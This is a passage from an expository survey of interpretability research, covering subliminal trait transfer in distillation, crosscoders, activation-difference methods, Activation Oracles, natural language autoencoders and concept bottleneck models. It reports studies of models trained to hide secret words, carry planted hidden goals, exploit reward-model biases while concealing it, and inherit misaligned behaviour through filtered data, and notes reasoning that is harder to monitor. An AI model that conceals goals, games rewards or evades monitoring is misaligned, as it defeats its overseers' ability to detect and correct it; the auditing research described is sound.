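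An engineer can use an explanation of GPT-2 to make a good first guess about which steps to look for in DistilGPT2, but not to work out where those steps happen in the student or how badly it will fail if one of them breaks.

### Word combinations and heat maps

A less detailed comparison, which also works on larger models, asks which combinations of input words drive an answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, use the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner. Let v be the network's score for the correct answer when only some of the words are visible. The interaction between the two words is

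I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither).

If these scores are 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 2.3. For larger sets of words, a similar formula alternately adds and subtracts the scores of all their subsets. Ten words have 1,023 interactions, which together reproduce the network's score exactly, whichever words are masked. Any function can be reproduced exactly in this way, so the exact fit isn't evidence that the network computes its answer like this.

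Wang and colleagues applied six distillation methods to students from three families of language models. Distillation pushed most interactions towards zero, especially those involving many words, and did so more than ordinary fine-tuning. They describe the student as keeping the teacher's important interactions and discarding the rest.

There is stronger evidence that students discard their teacher's interactions than that they keep them. In the three students with reported figures, 20–22% of the strongest tenth of interactions matched the teacher's before distillation and 21–32% did afterwards, compared with 10% expected by chance. Even the student with the most overlap missed more than two-thirds of the teacher's strongest interactions, so a word-level explanation of the teacher would often be wrong for the student.

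For image networks, Czufarow and Babin tested whether feature attribution still gives sensible heat maps after distillation. They distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34, which is about a third of its size, using five combinations of α and T. They measured how well the student's maps highlighted the objects in photographs, compared with those of a ResNet-34 trained without distillation. They produced the maps with Grad-CAM and with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds finer detail from guided backpropagation.

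With α = 0.1 and temperature T = 4, accuracy rose slightly, and the share of Grad-CAM's heat that fell on the object rose by 4.0%. With α = 0.9, accuracy fell and all four map scores got worse, one of them by 26.8%. Czufarow and Babin conclude that α matters far more than temperature. That holds for temperatures between 4 and 10. But with α = 0.5, the share of heat on the object was 5.9% above the baseline at a temperature of 1 and at least 4.7% below it at a temperature of 4.

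They also report that the fine-grained maps got worse in every setting. The share of heat on the object did fall in every setting, by about 8% or more, but the share of the hottest pixels on the object rose by about 5% in two of them. Guided backpropagation is also a doubtful basis for the comparison, since it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

The more basic limit is that the experiment scored the student's maps against outlines of the objects, not the teacher's maps. It therefore tests whether the student's explanations look reasonable, but not whether they match the teacher's.

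### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The students described so far lost or rearranged some of what their teachers had. A student can also acquire something that its training data doesn't seem to contain, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls.
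2. Have it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, discard any answer that isn't a properly formatted list, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

After training, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The rate rose for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Training on lists from a teacher without such an instruction had no comparable effect.

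More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model behave worse in general, and used the resulting model as a teacher. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded the 56% that were wrong or looked at all suspect. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

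Two results count against the possibility that the data contained hints the filters missed. Putting the same lists in a model's prompt, without any training, had no effect. Students based on a different model from the teacher also did not reliably pick up the preference, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

### Why the starting weights matter

A multi-task network with one backbone weight, w, shows how this can happen. The backbone computes h = w·x, and the two outputs are A = h and B = 3h. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training the teacher on task A moves its w to 1.2, which raises its output B from 3 to 3.6 for x = 1. A student that learns only to match B must also move its w to 1.2, so its output A matches the teacher's too.

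Another student starts with w = −1 and B = −3h. Its output B is also 3 at first, but training B to match 3.6 changes w to −1.2. This moves output A from −1 to −1.2, further from the teacher's output A.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small step εd that lowers some loss. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction εJᵀJd. The overlap between this and the teacher's direction is

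d · (εJᵀJd) = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points against the teacher's. If the overlap is above zero, a small enough step by the student also lowers the teacher's loss, whatever inputs the student trained on. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs disagree before the teacher learns anything, and that disagreement is much larger than the small change the teacher's training causes.

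The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it covers only one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas the language models took many steps on filtered samples of text. In a closer test, Cloud and colleagues gave a digit classifier extra outputs that had no task, and trained the teacher only to recognise digits. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits well by copying only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. This worked only if the student had the teacher's starting weights or, with a weaker effect, had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces the effect to the shared backbone, as in the one-weight example.

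In language models, identical starting weights help transfer greatly but are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models and counted a transfer as clear when the student beat every control. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs showed clear transfer, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points.

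Part of the signal in these models is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia but only 5–36% in another model family, OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so their order mattered in that model.

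### Replication on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for those models. In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, and added a third open model, Ministral8B (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*).

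They confirmed the effect, but it was strongest in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral, for reasons they could not identify. Qwen students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to prefer him, compared with 0.06% for the control. However, three animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers told to prefer them. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

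The lists themselves showed almost no sign of the trait. When the teacher preferred pandas, a simple classifier trained to separate its lists from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but someone who inspects only the data could easily miss the trait.

### A direction inside the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. The average difference is a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The student's activations moved in a similar direction during fine-tuning.

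Interventions support a causal role for the vector. When the researchers removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its lists, the lists passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the student's own vector to the original model made that model express the preference without any training. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed over half of the preference, so this single direction explains much of the effect but perhaps not all of it. For four of 16 animals, steering the original model with the vector had no effect, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

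Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with mid-sized LoRA matrices and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also largely depended on the system prompt being the same in training and testing. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. The effect does seem fragile, but "artifact" is too strong, because Tang and colleagues later produced it in Pythia while training all the weights, and the digit classifier didn't use LoRA.

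In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain how such a shift could build up. For each list, they compute a preference gap, which is the log probability a model gives the list under the biased instruction minus its average log probability under neutral ones. If the two log probabilities are −20.0 and −20.1, the gap is 0.1. The gap averaged over the teacher's own lists is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. Each list may then push the student slightly along the trait's direction, and thousands of small pushes add up if they outweigh the noise.

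The correlation between a single list's gap and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. They take this as evidence that the effects accumulate, but averaging over groups removes noise and would raise the correlation even if the effects did not accumulate.

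Their intervention is more convincing. They added a training penalty that applies only when the student drifts too far along the trait's direction. In Qwen, the rate of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points. Engineers can therefore use this account to suppress a trait during distillation, but only if someone has already thought to measure that trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to search more widely after training. The method compares a student's LoRA weights with directions for individual words, computed from the original model, and needs no access to the training data.

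## Fine-tuned language models: comparing the inside before and after

In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers traced a student model's new preference by comparing its activations with those of the model it started from. The same comparison works for any fine-tuned language model and is usually easier than explaining either model from scratch.

A fine-tuned model has the same layers as the original and starts from its weights, so the activation at a given position in a layer usually keeps roughly the same role. Networks that start from different random weights don't match up like this. Suppose a layer's activations for some text are (3, 7, 2) in the original model and (3, 7, 5) in the fine-tuned one. The difference is (0, 0, 3), so someone who only wants to know what fine-tuning changed can study the third activation without knowing what the first two encode.

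Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning works best if fine-tuning leaves most of the original in place, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that it does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities instead of creating new ones, and Prakash and colleagues, who found that it strengthens existing circuits. Merchant and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about BERT. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) points to more direct evidence from models that began to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The directions that controlled this behaviour already existed in the original models but became reliably active only after fine-tuning.

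The comparison also hides whatever the two models share. If the original already had a fault, subtracting its activations removes the fault from view.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Real layers have thousands of activations, and the difference between two models is seldom confined to one of them. Researchers therefore often translate the activations into a more readable form first. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

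f = max(0, W·a + b)

â = D·f + c

Here a is the list of activations, and f holds the strength of each item in the dictionary. Each column of D is one item's direction, and â is the reconstruction of a. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make â close to a, while a penalty on active items keeps most strengths at zero for any one input. The dictionary usually has several times as many items as the layer has activations.

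The two-neuron layer from the section on image classifiers can serve as an example. It represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a tree as (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder with one item for each could use the three formulas given there as its encoder. For the tree, the item strengths are (0, 0, 1), and D turns them back into (1, 1). A cat and a car together would also add up to (1, 1). But if the penalty is each item's strength times the length of its direction, the pair costs 2 and the tree costs only √2, about 1.41, so training favours the tree. (How much of this unmixing real networks need is part of the "already clean" dispute.)

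Training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two unrelated dictionaries, so item 2,026 in one need not match item 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by using one list of strengths for both models:

f = max(0, W_base·a_base + W_ft·a_ft + b)

â_base = D_base·f + c_base

â_ft = D_ft·f + c_ft

Each item k now has one direction in each decoder, d_base for the original model and d_ft for the fine-tuned model. The training loss is the sum of both reconstruction errors and, in the standard version, a penalty of f_k · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖) for each item.

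If only one model needs an item, training can shrink the item's direction in the other model to nothing. Researchers therefore judge whether an item is specific to the fine-tuned model by its relative length:

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

An R near 0.5 means that the models share the item, and an R near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses it. For example, R is 0.95 when the item's length is 0.1 in the original model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned one.

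### Items that only look new

The standard penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model. Kassem and colleagues name two such artefacts, shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Suppose a concept contributes 0.4 to the original model's activations and 2 to the fine-tuned model's, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount x of the original's contribution, the loss is (0.4 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 0. For the fine-tuned model, the loss is (2 − y)² + y, which is lowest at y = 1.5. The relative length should be 2/2.4, or 0.83, but comes out as 1 because the penalty has removed the concept from the reconstruction of the original model, an effect called shrinkage.

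In latent decoupling, one shared concept splits into two items. A single item with length 1 in both decoders and a strength of 5 adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the training penalty. The concept can also be represented by two items of the same strength, one with length 1 only in the original model's decoder and the other with length 1 only in the fine-tuned model's. Together they add 5 + 5 = 10. Because the penalties are equal, training doesn't favor the shared item, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning deleted one concept and created another.

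The usual fix is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest items across a batch of inputs, a fixed average of K per input, and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty on length, so short directions are no longer penalised less than long ones, and the split concept takes up two places instead of one.

BatchTopK doesn't solve a second problem. When fine-tuning changes something small and rare, reconstructing the change hardly lowers the total error, so the K places go to items that both models use all the time. Delta-Crosscoder counters this in three ways:

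- It designates 20% of the dictionary as shared and reserves the other 80% for differences, with a separate, smaller number of places for active items.
- It adds a loss for predicting the difference between the models from the reserved items alone, ‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base)·f_reserved‖².
- It has each model answer 100,000 general prompts and runs both models on all the resulting texts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

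Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with between one and nine billion weights. Researchers had fine-tuned these to treat false claims as true, to misbehave, to hide a secret word or to favour cats. For each model, they took the three reserved items with the most extreme relative lengths and added or subtracted their directions while the model answered unrelated questions. This reliably strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour, which earlier crosscoders had failed to do. In the model that had learned to favour cats from lists of numbers, one item responded to cats, numbers and game scores.

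Delta-Crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data by default, which an outside auditor might not have. Leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference. But Delta-Crosscoder only matched a technique by Minder and colleagues that needs no dictionary.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also use a crosscoder to compare two ways of fine-tuning the same model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of two Qwen models on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a teacher's worked solutions through supervised tuning, and the other learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The table shows some of their scores.

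| Model | Fine-tuning | Mathematics | Common-sense questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning both taught mathematics, but supervised tuning damaged other abilities, in one case severely. In the crosscoders, most items had a relative length near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised tuning produced many items above 0.8, along with some that only the original model used. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

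These crosscoders use the length penalty, so some of the exclusive items may be artefacts. The contrast between the training methods is more trustworthy than any single item, because the penalty was the same for both. Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive items settled early under supervised tuning but kept changing under reinforcement learning. This finding is less certain because they trained a separate crosscoder for each stage of training, and they warn that the same item may have different numbers in separately trained crosscoders. Some of the apparent change could be a failure to match items.

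They then looked for items that explain why training on mathematics improved other abilities. They found the items whose strength had risen most on questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and kept those that appeared in all five non-mathematical tasks. This left 50 items in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these items to zero in the reinforcement-trained models made those models fail 14–46% of the questions. Raising the items to a fixed high value in the original models made those models answer 12.5–56% of the questions correctly.

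Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge and lacked only a signal to use it. This fits the earlier findings about fine-tuning, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions that the original model had answered wrongly. Answering these again at random would correct about 25% of those with four options and 20% of those with five, and four of the ten reported gains are below 25%. The main results also include no comparison with randomly chosen items, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from merely disturbing the model. The smaller model's starting score on common-sense questions matches random guessing among five options, so reinforcement learning may partly have taught it how to answer such questions at all.

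### Reading the difference directly

The technique that Delta-Crosscoder only matched is the Activation Difference Lens. Minder and colleagues developed it to find out what somebody had fine-tuned a model to do, without seeing the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and average each difference over the passages.
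3. Translate the average differences into words. One tool for this is the logit lens, introduced in the chess section. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a model's run on a prompt made of repeated tokens, and records the token that the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read the answers.

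Although the passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, 20–80% of the top words Patchscope produced from the differences were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of model. The researchers also amplified the difference in a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response included "a cozy cat coffee".

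The method was tested on 33 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others gave dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice, or played a game in which they hid a secret word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The table shows how often it found the general purpose, and how often it also found specific details.

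| What the agent had | General purpose | Specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to the models, no differences | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is too large to be explained by grading. The differences stayed readable even when the researchers subtracted the version of the model from before its chat training, so the narrow fine-tuning stood out even against the much larger change that chat training made.

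A model fine-tuned on text about cake baking carries traces of baking even while reading the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because if every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the direction in which the fine-tuned and original models' activations differ, and replaced the fine-tuned model's values with the original's along that direction only. For example, if the direction is the first axis and the activations are (5, 2) in the fine-tuned model and (1, 3) in the original, the result is (1, 2). This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on unrelated text, as expected if the model had overfitted. In the third, the activations had moved so far from the original's that replacing values along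 almost any direction did harm.

If this explanation is right, the traces should also fade when the training data is more varied, and they did. Adding one passage of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. The models also learned the false facts somewhat less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

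Ordinary training resembles the varied case much more than the narrow one. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker traces in models adapted to a subject area. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained in the usual way. Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models were of the same four kinds, so the same doubt applies to its success. An overseer can expect the method to expose careless narrow fine-tuning, but anyone who wanted to hide the purpose of the fine-tuning could mix other text into the training data.

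### Activation Oracles

Patchscope uses a model that has not been trained to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Activation Oracles*, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study that takes activations and a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answers in words.

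The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation list v. At an early layer of the oracle, the method adds v to the placeholder's own activations h, after rescaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the method adds a vector of length 10 in v's direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the oracle with LoRA on about a million examples. In each example, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the original model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Training took 10 hours of high-end processor time for a model with eight billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

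The oracles were trained only on activations from original models. As a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues applied them to fine-tuned versions with secrets that the researchers knew but that never appeared in the text. They mixed general chat data into the fine-tuning of most of these models to avoid the easily readable traces that Minder and colleagues had found.

- Twenty models each hid a secret word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.
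- Another model secretly followed coded instructions. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.
- Several models had learned facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a name, the oracles identified things like the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained open model managed about 5%.
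- For models trained to give risky advice, an agent using the oracle did as well as one using the Activation Difference Lens. It typically identified the subject of the advice, but not that anything was wrong with the model.

These results make it unlikely that an oracle merely recovers the text the model was reading, since that text didn't contain the answers. But 21% is far too low to rely on a single answer. Methods that only prompt the model also beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

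Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and give no indication when an answer is uncertain. The question can also lead an oracle to make something up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in follow-up work at Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that simple rewording could raise or lower scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently made up a reason about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was basic, so better oracles may do this less.

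### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question about them. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations h into a text z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations more accurately.

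Copies of the original model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. This fraction rose from about 0.3–0.4 after this first stage to 0.6–0.8.

The training objective doesn't require the texts to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have learned a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the texts' ordinary meaning.

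The researchers also edited the texts to test whether their contents affect the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made related changes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were odd.

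A second edit gives better evidence because it didn't mention the output the researchers wanted. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text increased the share of odd answers more than random changes to the activations did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

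The most useful result for fine-tuning came from a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, and in one conversation before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data included prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This doesn't prove that the data caused the fault, but engineers had used an explanation of a hidden layer to work out where to look.

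In a controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden goal. It was first trained on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study, that described 52 supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed an item about chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the separate habits.

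The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so it had also learned the content of the invented documents and may have added knowledge that the activations didn't contain. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge still came from the suspect model, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what a particular layer encodes. The verbalizer's texts from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

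The texts that natural language autoencoders produce also often contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean history, one text included a historical source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims did not fall with training.

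Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the text the model was reading. Investigators most want claims about what the model was planning or suspected, but nobody has known correct answers to check those against. The researchers therefore recommend using the verbalizer's texts to form hypotheses and checking the hypotheses in other ways. They checked one such claim, that a model suspects a test, by changing conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker. The texts changed as expected, even when the model never mentioned a test. This supports using the texts to compare conditions, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular claim is true.

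### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has largely moved away from trying to understand models completely by decomposing them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. When that was the team's main aim, a text that is sometimes false and gives no mechanism would have seemed a poor substitute. Over the previous year, the team shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

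One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour.

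Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Two of the leading teams have therefore decided not to wait for full decomposition, though neither announcement is evidence that it is impossible. The Russian-language fault suggests that an incomplete explanation can already be useful.

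Monitoring and investigation probably need different tools. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each list of activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. That is acceptable for investigating a single incident, but not for monitoring everything a model does. Probes, sparse autoencoders and newer tools like the J++ lens take much less compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as a single linear map at each layer for reading out the concepts a model represents there.

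## Networks built with a hidden layer that people can correct

Designers can also choose what one hidden layer represents before training the network, so that a person can read the layer's values and overwrite them when they are wrong. The methods described so far all start from networks whose hidden layers nobody designed in this way.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a short list of named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrowed joint space". The second, f, computes the answer from that list alone, so the whole network is f(g(x)).

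Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such networks from ordinary ones. They gave one hidden layer as many units as there are concepts and added a loss, L_C, that pulls each unit towards its concept's label c. The usual loss, L_Y, compares the network's answer with the right one, y. They tried three ways of training:

- **Independent:** train g to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and separately train f on the true concepts to minimise L_Y(f(c), y).
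- **Sequential:** train g in the same way, then train f on g's predictions to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet. One network graded arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten features that radiologists had recorded. The other identified 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, in grades.

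| Network | Error on knees | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottlenecks' accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. That is true for the knees but overstated for the birds, where the independent bottleneck made over a third more errors. On knees, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The joint bottleneck also made fewer errors than the ordinary network (48% against 63%) when the researchers changed the backgrounds that went with each bird species.

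The multi-task network did best on birds, but correcting a concept it predicts doesn't change its species prediction, because it predicts concepts and species separately from one backbone.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a bottleneck has three concepts and a linear output:

severity = 0.2 + 1.0·narrowing + 0.8·spur + 0.4·sclerosis

Sclerosis is hardened bone. For one X-ray, the network predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.78. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, which removes the 0.64 and lowers the severity to 1.14. The radiologist does not need to know why the backbone detected a spur to make this correction.

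Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On the knee task, correcting two concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification also improved substantially, but only after several randomly chosen groups of concepts were corrected. Independent bottlenecks gained most, because their second part was trained on the recorded concepts. When a joint knee network was trained with too little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), corrections made its predictions slightly worse.

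These gains are probably somewhat overstated. In the bird experiment, the researchers assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. In the knee data, radiologists had recorded most features only for people with arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else, so some of the "true" concepts partly reflect the diagnosis.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let people make the corrections. Their 705 participants judged whether an email was fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model had six concepts and was right on 80% of the items.

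| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When they were excluded, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, and the improvement over showing the answer alone barely reached statistical significance. But excluding them undoes the random assignment, since people who edit may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so motivation is unlikely to fully explain the result on sparrows. Participants in the sparrow task changed 33% of the wrong concept values and only 5% of the right ones, so they edited sensibly but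 left most errors in place.

### Concept leakage

The main objection to these networks is that a unit's value can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose two patients in the knee example have no sclerosis, but the network sets the sclerosis unit to 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, because the second has bone cysts, which aren't on the list. The second patient's predicted severity is then 0.12 higher, which may be correct. But the unit no longer represents only sclerosis, and a radiologist who correctly sets it to 0 also deletes the information about cysts.

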